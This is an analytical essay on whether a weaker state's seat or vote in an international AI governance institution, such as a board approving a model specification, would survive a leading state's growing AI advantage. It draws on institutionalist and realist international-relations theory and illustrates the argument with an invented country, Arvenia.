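# Whether a weaker state's voice in international institutions survives a shift of power toward AI leaders

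## What is a weaker state offered when it is offered a voice, and what would it mean for that voice to survive?

Many proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) between states rest on a bargain. Some states agree not to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. In exchange, the states that do build it give them money, access to the finished models, a promise of defence, or a say in how the technology develops. Money can be paid before anyone has given anything up, and the recipient then controls it. But the leading state (the one ahead in AI) has to honour a say again at each new decision, and by then it may be much stronger than when it signed. A weaker state is one that gave up frontier AI or never had it. Whether its voice can outlast such a shift of power is an old question about international institutions, but AI could make the shift larger and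 faster than earlier ones.

### The bargain

Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, lists many offers the US government could make to other states in its own interest, and sorts them into four clusters. The financial offers include aid, infrastructure and even a percentage of an index of AI profits. The frontier AI offers are mostly forms of supervised access to American models, perhaps one to three generations old. The national security offers range from defences against bioweapons to a place under the nuclear umbrella. The fourth cluster, "seats at the table", is more modest than its name suggests. The examples are adding tests to the suite on which developers evaluate US models, sending scientists to a joint safety effort, sitting on ethics commissions, attending high-stakes conferences, receiving regular briefings, and holding "some sort of decision rights" over development and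 deployment. Only the last would give other states a say in decisions, and even there Justen has in mind that they contribute to deliberations while Washington keeps primary control.

Justen also separates benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver about where it was, from power-sharing, which shifts it. A seat with real decision-making power counts as power-sharing. Justen's own examples include offensive weapons, the weights of frontier models (the trained numbers that make a model what it is) and a veto over key deployments. Justen concedes that the line is fuzzy, because a large enough payment that nobody can take back also changes who is powerful. The distinction still matters because a state that closes its own AI programme gives up power, and ordinary benefits may not make up for the loss. In Justen's example, China could stop its most advanced work,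 then see the US break the deal and keep complete control of the technology, leaving China with "little to show for its costly commitment".

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, found that calls for sharing are motivated by growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and geopolitics. The geopolitical motives are the ones that appeal to a leading state's self-interest. If access to benefits depends on following safety standards, more states will follow them. A state that expects a share of the benefits loses less by dropping out of a race, so it has less reason to cut corners to stay in. Some shared tools also protect the state that provides them. For example, the US gives China satellite-tracking data because a collision in orbit hurts both. Sharing also wins diplomatic support, for instance for export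 controls on AI chips, which the US has had to coordinate with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes another motive, which lasts only while neither the US nor China knows who will win. Until then, each may prefer a guaranteed 20% of later power to a 20% chance of all of it.

None of these reasons requires a vote in particular, and access or cash would serve several of them about as well. Dennis and colleagues treat development resources, access to AI systems and financial proceeds as the three main things to share, and mention "Sharing Governance" only near the end, as a possible additional form. It is easier to show that governance needs to be shared than that the leading state has an interest in sharing it. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN report on seven AI governance initiatives, in which the G7 countries took part in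 all seven and 118 countries took part in none. Justen also points out that the bargain creates an awkward incentive, because a state that expects compensation for stopping an activity has a reason to start it.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is one of the few proposals with actual voting rules. It sketches a US-led coalition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Countries outside the coalition that stop training frontier models count as "in good standing" and get cheap but restricted access to the models, the right to trade in AI products, a commitment that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of a 10% slice of the equity. Votes are allocated by equity, but a seat on the board of governors requires more than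 1% of the investment. If most of the world qualified for the 10% slice, hardly any country would reach 1% through its allotment alone. Effective influence goes to nine founding members: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share sensitive intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry needs. Among weaker states, then, only those that already have some leverage get much say in decisions.

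Other designs give weaker states less say. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the US and China are the only initial members of the agreement's governing council, though states with significant power or leverage over AI may join later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) covers several voting models for a joint project, including one vote per state and the International Monetary Fund's contribution-weighted votes. According to its analysis, the US government would more likely make the decisions itself and only notify or consult its partners.

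For now the offer of a voice is hypothetical. On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of Finland's president. They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. The text does not mention votes or vetoes. The next day President Trump told the General Assembly that the US rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). In the meantime, weaker states have access to American AI models at Washington's discretion. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) describes how the US government cut off foreign use of two models from the American developer Anthropic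 in June 2026 and later lifted the restriction.

### Voice, seats and influence

A state has a voice when others recognise its right to take part in a joint decision. That right can be a vote, a veto, a seat on a council, or only a duty on others to consult it. Consultation obliges the leading state to listen before it acts as it likes, while a veto, on paper, lets the weaker state stop it. Weighted votes, permanent seats, and rules that require separate majorities in separate blocs fall between the two. All of these appear in *lit review of some international organisations*, a survey of voting rules, which also describes the basic trade-off in choosing a majority. A higher threshold means fewer states can be outvoted, but it makes decisions harder to reach because more states must agree.

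An entrenched seat is a seat or vote that the rules let others remove only with the holder's consent or a very large majority. Entrenchment does not by itself determine which matters come before the body, so a state could hold an entrenched seat on a committee that handles nothing important.

An especially important matter that could come before such a body is the model specification, the written set of rules and values that developers train an AI model to follow. It covers questions such as which requests the model refuses, whose instructions prevail when two users conflict, and what the model does if an official orders something unlawful. Whoever builds AGI first will have to choose a specification, according to *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, and the most obvious chooser is the project's governing board. If AI systems come to do much of the work of ministries, armies and firms,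 a vote on the specification would be a vote on how that work is done. That influence would make the vote valuable to a weaker state and hard for those who control the project to give away.

A state can have a formal vote and no influence over the result. In Forethought's proposal, the US holds 52% of the votes and most decisions take a simple majority, so on those decisions the other members can never change the result, however they vote. A short list of major decisions, including changes to the fundamental parts of the model specification, needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Two-thirds of the nine founding members is six, so any four of America's eight founding partners can block a change. They cannot pass one without the US, because the other members together hold well short of two-thirds of the votes. Forethought intends this arrangement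 because it thinks that letting the US "call the shots day to day" makes the plan more feasible and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

States also draw influence from outside the institution. A country whose factories the chip industry cannot replace will be heard whether or not it has a vote. A leading state has an outside option, meaning whatever it can obtain without the institution's agreement. The better that option is, the less the state loses by ignoring a vote that formally binds it.

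A decisive AI advantage, at the far end of that scale, is a lead in AI large enough that its holder could impose its will on all other states. The term adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which *Superintelligence* (2014) defines as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* explains that whether an advantage is decisive depends on its holder's situation. A technology that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and domination may require more than the power to destroy. So a state can have the best AI, even by a wide margin, and still lack a decisive advantage.

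Justen notes that if other states come to believe the US could one day break its promises with little or no penalty, they may refuse deals they would otherwise want, even before the US has that power. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have both the power and the incentive to break it.

### Three tests of survival

A voice can fail while the treaty that granted it stays in force, so it helps to define survival precisely. The tests below are ordered from easiest to hardest, and a voice that passes one also passes those above it.

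1. The seat still exists.
2. The leading state still brings its decisions to the body.
3. The holder's vote still changes outcomes.

Suppose an invented country, Arvenia, closes its one serious AI laboratory. In return, it gets one of ten seats on a board that approves the model specification for the leading state's AI systems. Any change to the specification requires eight votes, and nobody may remove Arvenia from the board without its consent. In its first year, the board adopts a clause under which the models refuse to help any government break into a member's computer networks. Some years later, the leading state is far ahead of everyone else and wants the clause removed.

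Arvenia's voice could also fail by abolition or exit, if the leading state dissolves the board or leaves it. Entrenchment is a weak guard against exit, because it stops the other members from voting Arvenia out but doesn't stop the leading state from leaving with its models. Treaties usually allow a member to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed arms control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found that they mainly set out what happens when a single state wants to leave. For an agreement to limit frontier AI, Finke recommends four months' notice, which is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements. Omitting the exit clause makes lawful departure harder, though the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties still allows it in narrow cases where circumstances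 have changed fundamentally in a way the parties did not foresee. If the leading state does leave, Arvenia at least knows that it has lost its say, and can reopen its laboratory if it still has the people and the chips.

The leading state could instead stay on the board and bypass it. Bypass means getting a result outside an institution when its rules stand in the way, by acting alone, using another body or leaving. Here the leading state sends delegates to every meeting but trains a separate model for its intelligence services, under a specification that the board never sees. The board continues to approve the rules for the public model, and Arvenia's vote counts in full on decisions that matter less each year. Arvenia may not notice, because it can't tell what share of the important decisions still reaches the board without knowing about those that don't.

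Arvenia's loss of influence is hardest to recognise when it keeps its seat and the leading state brings the change to the board, follows the procedure exactly, and wins. The leading state may have told three doubtful members that they would otherwise lose access to its models. Arvenia itself may vote yes, because its hospitals and tax office now run on those models. Dennis and colleagues warn that once a country relies on foreign AI systems, the supplier can threaten to withdraw them unless the country adopts certain policies.

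The voting record alone cannot establish whether a state's vote changes outcomes, because that depends on what would have happened without it. When eight of ten votes are needed, Arvenia's refusal is decisive only if exactly two other members also refuse. If Arvenia never casts a deciding vote in ten years, it may have lost its influence. It is equally possible that the leading state counts votes beforehand and drops any proposal that Arvenia and two other members would block, in which case Arvenia has real influence that doesn't appear in the minutes.

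Students of international relations disagree about how far Arvenia could count on its seat. Institutionalists hold that rules states accept early can restrain one of them after it becomes dominant. On this view, an entrenched seat protects Arvenia from domination even after the leading state no longer needs its help. Realists hold that institutions follow the distribution of power and give way when it shifts. They would expect the leading state to bypass Arvenia's vote once respecting it required a significant sacrifice.

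## Why might an entrenched seat protect a weaker state after power shifts?

The most developed institutionalist answer comes from the political scientist G. John Ikenberry, who wanted to explain why America's alliances outlived the Cold War. Realists such as John Mearsheimer had expected them to loosen once the Soviet threat was gone. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry (1998) replied that realists had overlooked how institutions bind their members and how far the US had held back from using its power. *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) extended the argument to the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945.

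### The bargain a dominant state offers

A state that wins a great war gains what Ikenberry calls a "windfall" of power. It can dominate the other states, go home and leave them to their disputes, or try to turn its temporary advantage into an order that they accept. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, so a leader that wants their acceptance has to reassure them. It therefore accepts limits on how it uses its power, and in return they commit themselves to rules that suit it. The leader gives up some immediate gains in exchange for lasting consent, which takes less effort than forcing every state to comply on every issue.

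Signing is risky for the weaker states too. They tie themselves more closely to a state that could dominate them, and if they expect its power to fade, they might gain by waiting for better terms. Ikenberry thinks they sign anyway when the gap in power is large, because having no agreement is then more dangerous.

An entrenched seat is supposed to protect a weaker state much as a constitution protects a party that loses an election. The losing party expects to lose many policy arguments for a few years, but it can accept the result because the constitution stops the winner from using office to make its victory permanent. Arvenia, the invented country, has a vote on the model specification. If the bargain works, the leading state could still grow stronger, but Arvenia's entrenched seat would limit what that state could do to it with the extra strength.

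The leader's motive for maintaining institutions depends heavily on whether it expects to decline. Ikenberry's typical leader is at its peak and expects to decline, so it builds institutions that will preserve some of its advantages when it is weaker. In *Power and liberal order*, Ikenberry (2005) applies this to the US after the Cold War, arguing that American officials would have a reason to loosen their commitments only if they thought American dominance would last forever.

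The AI bargain resembles the one of 1945 in its terms but not in its timing. A state about to pull ahead in AI signs the agreement before it has won, while it still needs others to hold back, and expects to be strongest afterwards. It would share the leading state's motive in 1945 only if it believed that its lead might one day end.

### Why the others might believe the promise

A leader's promise of restraint gives weaker states little protection if the leader can abandon it at any time. Ikenberry's remedy is "binding" institutions, such as security alliances, which tie states together and make sudden changes of course harder. How well they work depends on the size of the power gap after a war and on whether the states involved are democracies.

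Democracy matters because it makes a leading state easier to predict and influence. Ikenberry argues that open lawmaking in the US reduces surprises, and that the many ways into Washington's decision-making give foreign governments a chance to affect how the US uses its power. They can have this kind of voice without holding a seat in an international institution.

Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) explains the value of openness with an example from the used-car market. Buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, so they offer a price that allows for a bad one, and owners of good cars often decide not to sell. Similarly, a government that makes its decisions in secret may sincerely intend to keep an agreement, but its partners will discount the promise because they can't check it. Open governments look chaotic and leak a lot, but they can show others more of what they intend. A leading state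 could have competitive elections and a free press and still run its most advanced AI work in secret. Arvenia would then be unable to check the leading state's promises about AI, the matter it cared about most.

The three postwar settlements fit the theory fairly well. In 1815 Britain led, but a proposed general security guarantee failed, mainly because the states could not make binding commitments. Tsar Alexander I of Russia, for example, had a highly personal and eccentric foreign policy. In 1945 the power gap was much wider, the main Western states were democracies, and the US led the way in founding the United Nations, NATO, and the Bretton Woods monetary institutions. The 1919 settlement fits less well, because democracies were prevalent among the Western powers and European leaders wanted an American security commitment. Ikenberry thinks a bargain was within reach and blames its failure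 on Woodrow Wilson's stubborn convictions, America's poor use of its power, and missed opportunities.

That may be right, but it leaves the theory with one clear success in three attempts, which is too few to show whether democracy or the size of the power gap mattered more. As Ikenberry acknowledges, the Cold War also gave the Western states a reason to cooperate, so even that success is not clean evidence for the theory. And binding institutions can reassure other states only while the leader cares whether they trust it. A leader that expects to need no further agreements has much less reason to maintain a reputation for keeping them.

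### Why institutions can outlast the power that built them

Once an institution exists, governments and firms arrange their affairs around it. Ikenberry relies on the economic idea of increasing returns, in which an arrangement becomes more valuable as more activity depends on it. A rival arrangement has to be better by enough to make up for the disruption of switching, so even a body that nobody would design today can be worth keeping.

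Keohane explained much of why states may keep a regime going after the conditions that helped create it have disappeared. A regime is the set of shared principles, rules and procedures by which states handle an issue. It gives its members a place to negotiate, information about one another, and standards for judging who has kept their word. Once states have set it up, each further issue is easier to handle. A regime also links issues. A discriminatory tariff is a minor quarrel on its own, but under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) it was a violation that justified retaliation and could affect negotiations on many other matters.

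The underlying logic is a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading state gets 3 in each round when both sides keep the rules, 4 in a round when it alone breaks them, and 2 in every round after that, because one violation ends cooperation for good. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight the state gives the next round relative to the present one. Keeping the rules is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total, and breaking them is worth 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). The state does at least as well by keeping the rules if *d* is at least one half.

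Suppose better AI makes a collapse less harmful to the leading state, so that it earns 2.5 without its partners instead of 2. It must now give the future a weight of at least two thirds. If it earns 2.9 alone, the threshold rises to about 0.91, and if it does as well without its partners as with them, no amount of patience is enough. Keohane's mechanism therefore protects others only if the leading state wants to go on dealing with the same partners and loses something if they stop.

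Keohane's *After Hegemony* also concerns the opposite power shift from the one that worries Arvenia, since it examines whether cooperation can survive when a dominant state declines. Keohane (2016), in *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, recalls writing the book against predictions that the collapse of American dominance would bring a new era of conflict. When a leader declines, the other states can share the work of maintaining the regime, and their threats of retaliation carry more weight. Those threats carry less weight when a leader pulls further ahead.

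A regime can survive even if its weaker members have little influence in it. Keohane says that the preferences of the most powerful states count for most, and that weak states may join because powerful ones have made refusal too damaging. During and just after the Second World War, for example, the US controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves and increased its own control of Middle Eastern oil, which made it harder for Britain to resist American plans for the postwar economy. Of the three tests of survival, Keohane's argument helps most with the first, whether the seat still exists. If the argument is right, the leading state also has some reason to keep bringing business to the body, but there is little assurance that Arvenia's vote will change the result.

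### Why a realist would also want a seat

A weaker state can want a seat without having much faith in institutions. In *The Maastricht Treaty, Economic and Monetary Union and the neo-realist research programme* (1995), the realist political scientist Joseph Grieco tried to explain why members of the European Community agreed to form a monetary union. They already belonged to the European Monetary System, which linked their exchange rates, and Germany dominated it. Grieco argued that weaker partners in such an arrangement will press for rules that give them an effective voice, because otherwise the stronger partner will dominate them. For France, monetary union meant giving up its national currency and gaining a share in decisions that Germany had largely been making alone.

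Grieco points out that Hans Morgenthau, a founder of modern realism, gave a similar account of the European Coal and Steel Community in 1958, describing it as a way for France to limit and channel German power. *State interests and institutional rule trajectories* (Grieco, 1996) developed the Maastricht case further, and Ikenberry cites that article for the term "voice opportunities".

Grieco's thesis explains what weaker states ask for, but not when a stronger state will agree or whether the seats will be worth having once it does, which the record of the European Central Bank can help test. A stronger state will agree only if it wants something that the weaker ones can withhold, and wants it enough to give up some control. In AI, the thesis implies that states with some leverage will ask for a vote on the model specification rather than settle for access to the finished models, since access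 leaves the leading state in control of the rules. It also suggests why Forethought's proposal favours the countries that the chip industry needs.

### The value of other people's consent

A leading state may also respect a vote because decisions meet less resistance when they come through a body that others regard as legitimate. Ikenberry gives this as one of the main reasons for the US to keep working through multilateral institutions. Weaker states may be unable to form an alliance against the US, but they can still cooperate slowly and undermine its policies. In democracies, leaders may win votes at home by resisting American pressure.

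Ikenberry's example is the war in Iraq. The US had failed to bring its major NATO partners into the conflict, so it had no ready pool of well-trained allied troops to call on. It had to persuade governments one at a time, and some of them faced pressure at home to withdraw. The US still fought the war, but it had to give more in return for help than it would have if its allies had agreed in advance. Keohane makes a similar point about trade. States can break the rules because no higher authority stops them, but the lack of legitimacy puts them at a significant disadvantage.

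Dominance makes legitimacy harder to gain. Ikenberry observes that during the Cold War, America's allies could regard its power as part of a common defence against the Soviet Union. When the Soviet Union disappeared, it became easier to ask why the US should make the rules. A state with a decisive AI advantage would presumably face the same question more often. The historian Roland reviewed *After Victory* as the Bush administration was signalling that it would act alone if necessary. Roland highlighted Ikenberry's point that the restraints American officials complained about had helped make American power durable and acceptable.

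This mechanism works only if the leading state wants other governments to help willingly, for example by sending troops or enforcing laws. It also protects the institution better than it protects any one member. A board that approved every proposal would soon convince nobody, so the leading state has some reason to let it refuse sometimes. But the leading state could get most of the legitimacy it wanted from the larger members while ignoring Arvenia. The mechanism protects Arvenia's vote only if overriding it would make the whole procedure look like a sham.

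### A wide gap makes binding easier and breaking easier

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry argues that a wider power gap makes binding institutions easier to build. The leading state has more to offer and can more easily give up short-term gains, while weaker states are keener to get any restraint on it. By this argument, 1945 was a better opportunity to build such institutions than 1815 or 1919.

But the same gap in power makes it easier for the leading state to ignore the institutions later. Ikenberry writes that after the Soviet collapse, failure to agree hurt the US less than it hurt other states, so the US could more easily refuse or act alone. It also had reasons to renegotiate its old bargains. Weaker states could no longer join a rival camp or threaten to, although some of them also needed American protection less than before.

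America's postwar alliances suggest a way to reconcile the two claims. The US joined a multilateral alliance in Europe but made a series of bilateral pacts in East Asia, which it dominated more thoroughly. A wide gap in power is therefore not enough to produce binding institutions. Ikenberry gives two reasons for the difference. Europe had several states of roughly equal size that could form a multilateral pact, and East Asia did not. The US also wanted less from East Asia. In Europe it wanted to unite the continent, support centrist democracies and build a bulwark against communism, and it could not do these things by force. In East Asia it could get most of what it wanted without giving up as much freedom of action.

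The size of the power gap matters less than what the leader still needs from others and cannot simply take. A leader with a wide advantage and an ambitious agenda has both the means and the motive to bind itself. If AI widened the gap while also reducing what the leading state needed, East Asia would be a closer precedent than Europe. Even in Europe, by Ikenberry's own account, the restraints on American policy were minimal. This is one of the more discouraging facts for a weaker state, because NATO is among the theory's best examples of a dominant power binding itself.

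### Can an institution bind the state that built it?

Schweller's *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001) praised Ikenberry's account of strategic restraint but doubted that binding institutions effectively limit a dominant state. Jervis, Nau and Schweller continued the argument in a 2002 exchange of letters, *Institutionalized Disagreement*. Nau quotes Schweller's core objection, that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states". A strong state that controls an institution can use it to bind others and need not let it bind itself, while an institution independent of that state lacks the power to hold it to anything.

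According to Schweller, the Western alliance survived the Cold War because the other industrial democracies shared America's goals and values and had no reason to fear it. On this account, the institutions lasted because relations were already peaceful. Arvenia's safety would then depend on the leading state's intentions, and the seat would add little.

Nau agrees that Ikenberry gives institutions too much credit. If power gaps and democracy determine whether binding institutions appear, then they are the main causes and the institutions are largely a result. But Nau also thinks Schweller's answer is strange for a realist, because realists expect great powers to expand when they can, and Schweller explained American restraint by shared values. Schweller replied that the US had in fact expanded rather than held back, enlarging NATO and sending troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and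 the Balkans.

Robert Jervis gives the best defence of institutions in the exchange. He largely accepts that they can't stop a major power once its leaders have decided to break the rules, but argues that they can change what those leaders want, and what tools they have, long before that decision. Officials get used to working through an institution, and interest groups emerge that support it. Institutions can also affect which weapons a state has. Germany, for instance, has no nuclear weapons, which Jervis attributes largely to NATO meeting many of West Germany's needs for security and status.

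Arvenia's seat therefore seems more promising as a way to influence the leading state early than as a last-minute veto. If the board had persuaded that state early on not to develop separate models outside the board's supervision, the state would have to build them before it could bypass the board years later. The protection would still be weaker than in the nuclear case, because a state that already has the chips and trained staff could probably produce a model with a different specification much faster than Germany could produce an arsenal. Habits and loyalties also take years to form, and AI might advance too quickly for that. Jervis adds that America's power and insularity let it resist much of this influence, and he finds Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry on that point.

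Schweller proposed testing this by checking whether states depart from an institution's rules more or less often as the dominant state declines. If they comply more even then, the institution has probably changed them. AI calls for the reverse test, which would count how often a leading state departs from the rules as it grows stronger. The closest case in Ikenberry's material is the period after 1991. NATO survived and grew in those years, which favours the institutionalists more than many realists expected, though its survival fits Schweller's explanation as well as Ikenberry's.

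The evidence from those years also concerns allies more than rivals. Glaser (2019) criticises the concept of a liberal international order for focusing on relations among its members and neglecting their relations with states outside it. Ikenberry does make one claim about an outsider, arguing that Soviet leaders put up so little resistance to German reunification partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to take advantage of them. But the Soviet Union had no vote in those institutions, and Russia had none when NATO later expanded eastward. China would be in a similar position if it gave up frontier AI and relied on rules made by an American-led coalition it had not joined.

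Ikenberry has since conceded that his first statements about the continuity of the order after 1989 were too strong. *Reflections on After Victory* (Ikenberry 2019) tests the arguments of *After Victory*, published in spring 2001, against the Iraq War, the rise of China, and what he calls the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. The last of these is especially awkward for the theory because it did not follow a sudden growth in American power. It followed an election that brought in a government that valued the old bargains less. Democracy makes a leading state's promises more credible in many ways, but it also lets voters replace the people who made them.

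## Why might institutions follow power instead?

Realists doubt that the restraints Ikenberry describes would bind a dominant state against its will. Mearsheimer (1994) made their most sweeping case in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, when Western governments hoped to build Europe's security on NATO, the European Community and similar bodies. Later work is more useful to a weaker state because it identifies specific ways a strong member can get what it wants from a body where others have votes.

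### Mearsheimer and two replies

Mearsheimer assumes that no authority stands above states, that every state has some ability to hurt others, that none can be sure what the others intend, that all want to survive, and that all think strategically about how to do so. He infers that states fear one another, rely on themselves, and try to gain power at one another's expense. They do cooperate, but each worries that its partner will gain more or will cheat. Cheating is most dangerous in military affairs, because weapons can shift the balance of power fast enough for the cheat to win decisively. A hidden AI programme could pose the same danger.

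In such a world, the strongest states write the rules to keep or enlarge their share of power. Institutions therefore mostly reflect the distribution of power and "matter only on the margins". Mearsheimer grants that NATO helped prevent a third world war and win the Cold War, but he credits the peace to the balance between two superpowers and treats NATO as an American tool for managing that balance. By this reasoning, the seat of Arvenia, the invented country, reflects the leverage it had when it signed and will lose its force when that leverage goes.

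Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, replied that Mearsheimer's forecasts had gone wrong. Five years after he predicted the decline of NATO and the European Community, both were expanding. They also asked why governments would commit money and reputation to bodies that make no difference. They pointed to an apparent contradiction in his argument, since an institution that helped win the Cold War must have had some effect. They argue that institutions work together with power. NATO could not have kept the peace under all conditions, but it mattered under the conditions that existed.

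The evidence that institutions can change what states do is real but only partly relevant to Arvenia. One study found that new rules on ships' tanks sharply reduced the oil that crews deliberately discharged at sea. Another found that Britain got its European partners to keep up sanctions on Argentina during the Falklands War partly because the European Community let members link the sanctions to a dispute over budget contributions. Neither case involves a weaker state using its vote to hold back a much stronger one.

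Keohane and Martin accept that the distribution of power shapes institutions, that institutions do little when only two states are involved and their interests are completely opposed, and that nobody yet understood well when institutions matter most. Mearsheimer accepts that states use institutions and that NATO had some effect. The two sides still disagree about what happens when power shifts but the rules stay the same. Keohane and Martin proposed looking for cases in which underlying conditions had changed quickly while institutions stayed much the same. Arvenia would face this situation if the leading state's AI improved rapidly.

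Ruggie (1995), in *The False Premise of Realism*, uses the history of American policy to argue against realism. President Truman could have defended Western Europe with separate guarantees or a set of two-way alliances. He chose a treaty that promised every member equal protection, over the objections of the diplomat George Kennan, who wanted specific, temporary commitments that depended on circumstances. The US also promoted European unification, although a realist would worry about helping an ally become a competitor. Ruggie concedes that neither policy would have happened without the Soviet threat, and that realism "got a great many things right" about the postwar world.

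This history shows that a dominant state's leaders may want strong institutions, which is more than Mearsheimer allows. It is weaker evidence that institutions can restrain leaders who don't want them. Ruggie says Roosevelt designed the United Nations to be used by the permanent members of the Security Council but not against them. When Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, President Eisenhower went to the UN to stop them, and Ruggie counts this as a case of an American president taking an institution seriously. But Britain and France were permanent members and used their vetoes. The matter then moved to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, the US put heavy economic pressure on Britain, and the invaders withdrew. Even permanent seats with vetoes did not protect Britain and France once the strongest member opposed them.

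### When the others can go ahead without you

In *Ruling the World*, Lloyd Gruber accepts that institutions can sustain cooperation and examines who gains from it. He rejects economists' common assumption that a state that joins an arrangement voluntarily must expect to be better off than before. In his account, some members are worse off than before the arrangement existed, but they stay because the winners would carry on without them. He calls the winners' position "go-it-alone power".

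Suppose Arvenia values the present situation, with no international board for AI, at 5. The leading state and its closest partners then announce a board that will set the terms on which everyone gets access to advanced models. Staying out is now worth 2 to Arvenia, and joining is worth 3. Arvenia joins without being threatened, but it is 2 worse off than before. Refusing to join would not have restored the situation it valued at 5.

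Gruber (2004), in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, argues that when states design institutions, the preferences that count most are those of the states that mind least if there is no agreement, or that can remove the status quo as an option. His main cases are the North American Free Trade Agreement and European monetary union. Once a trade agreement between the US and Canada took effect in 1989, Mexico could no longer choose to have all three countries trade on the old terms. It could join its neighbours or compete with Canada from outside.

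Grieco had instead seen monetary union as a success for Germany's weaker partners. Both readings may be right, for different countries. France had enough leverage to get a say in the decisions. A smaller or more reluctant member faced a project that was likely to go ahead without it, so its signature is poor evidence that it preferred monetary union to what it had before.

Rosecrance (2001), in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praised Gruber's insight into why states join such bodies, but disagreed with his explanation of why states now join forces less often against a stronger power (balancing). That question matters to Arvenia because if the states outside the board could build something worthwhile together, Arvenia would get more than 2 by refusing, and the founders would have to offer better terms. The founders also need to be able to do without the state they leave out. They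 can go ahead without Arvenia, but perhaps not without the country that makes the chips.

### The price of acting outside the Security Council

Gruber's argument is about joining institutions. Erik Voeten's *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001) applied similar reasoning to votes inside an existing one. As Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) recounts, Voeten started from the large increase in cooperation through the Security Council after the Cold War. He argued that this happened because the US could now act without the Council, not because the members had come to agree or the Council had become stronger. Russia and China could still veto a resolution, but a veto would not necessarily stop the US from acting, and a resolution at least gave them some influence over the action.

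A simplified version with invented numbers shows how much a veto is then worth. Suppose the possible outcomes of a crisis range from 0, where nobody acts, to 10, the result the superpower wants. A member with a veto prefers 0. If the superpower acts alone, it gets 10 but loses *c* in troops, money and goodwill. It will therefore reject any resolution that gives it less than 10 − *c*.

| Cost of acting alone (*c*) | Value to the superpower of acting alone | Best result the veto holder can get |
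|---|---|---|
| 12 | −2 | 0, because the threat to act is empty |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |

The veto is equally entrenched in all three rows. When acting alone costs more than the result is worth, the veto works as intended under the UN Charter. When it costs less, the veto holder can move the outcome away from 10 by at most *c*, and will tend to vote for the resolution or abstain because the alternative is worse. A run of agreed resolutions can therefore occur either because the members share a view or because one of them has a good outside option.

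The post applies the idea to Syria. In September 2013 the US was threatening strikes over the Syrian government's use of chemical weapons, and Russia opposed the strikes. The two governments agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical arsenal and prepared to take the plan to the Council. President Obama had asked Congress to authorise the strikes and might well have lost the vote, so the outside option was far from certain. The threat was still apparently enough to change what Russia would accept.

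*Coercion Through IOs* (Thompson, 2006) argues that a powerful state able to act alone has a reason to go to the Council because doing so gives other countries information. Foreign leaders and their publics cannot easily tell whether a state that threatens force has limited aims, or what its policy will lead to. If a body whose members have varied and representative preferences approves the policy, these leaders and publics learn something about both and are more likely to support it. A state that goes around the body gives up that support, which adds to *c*.

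Thompson's argument implies that approval from a state with different interests is worth more than approval from a loyal ally, which would probably have approved anyway. Arvenia's independence could therefore be a reason to give it a seat, provided that the leading state still wants support from countries that would be reassured by Arvenia's vote. There is some sign of this in the Council, where those who draft resolutions often seek unanimity even though the Charter doesn't require it. This gives more influence to the elected members, who have no veto.

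### Equal votes and unequal markets

World trade is a harder test for realists because its formal rules are unusually favorable to weak states. Under the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), members have normally decided by consensus, so any one of them can formally block a decision. Yet Richard Steinberg's article *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) found that the largest economies dominated the results. According to Steinberg, members launched trade rounds by bargaining under the rules, where a proposal has to leave everybody better off and the results are fairly even. They closed the rounds, when the binding obligations were set, by bargaining with leverage from outside the rules, "invisibly weighting" the votes. This kind of bargaining produces lopsided results and may leave some members worse off.

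A country's leverage came mainly from the size of its market, which it could offer to open further or threaten to close. Steinberg (2022), in *The Rise and Decline of a Liberal International Order*, puts the American share of GATT members' combined economic output at about 75% in 1948. Officials in Washington drafted most of the original GATT text, changed it to let Britain keep trade preferences for its former colonies, and in effect presented it to the other members as a finished deal. Between roughly 1970 and 1995, the US needed Europe's help, and together they had about 60% of the members' output.

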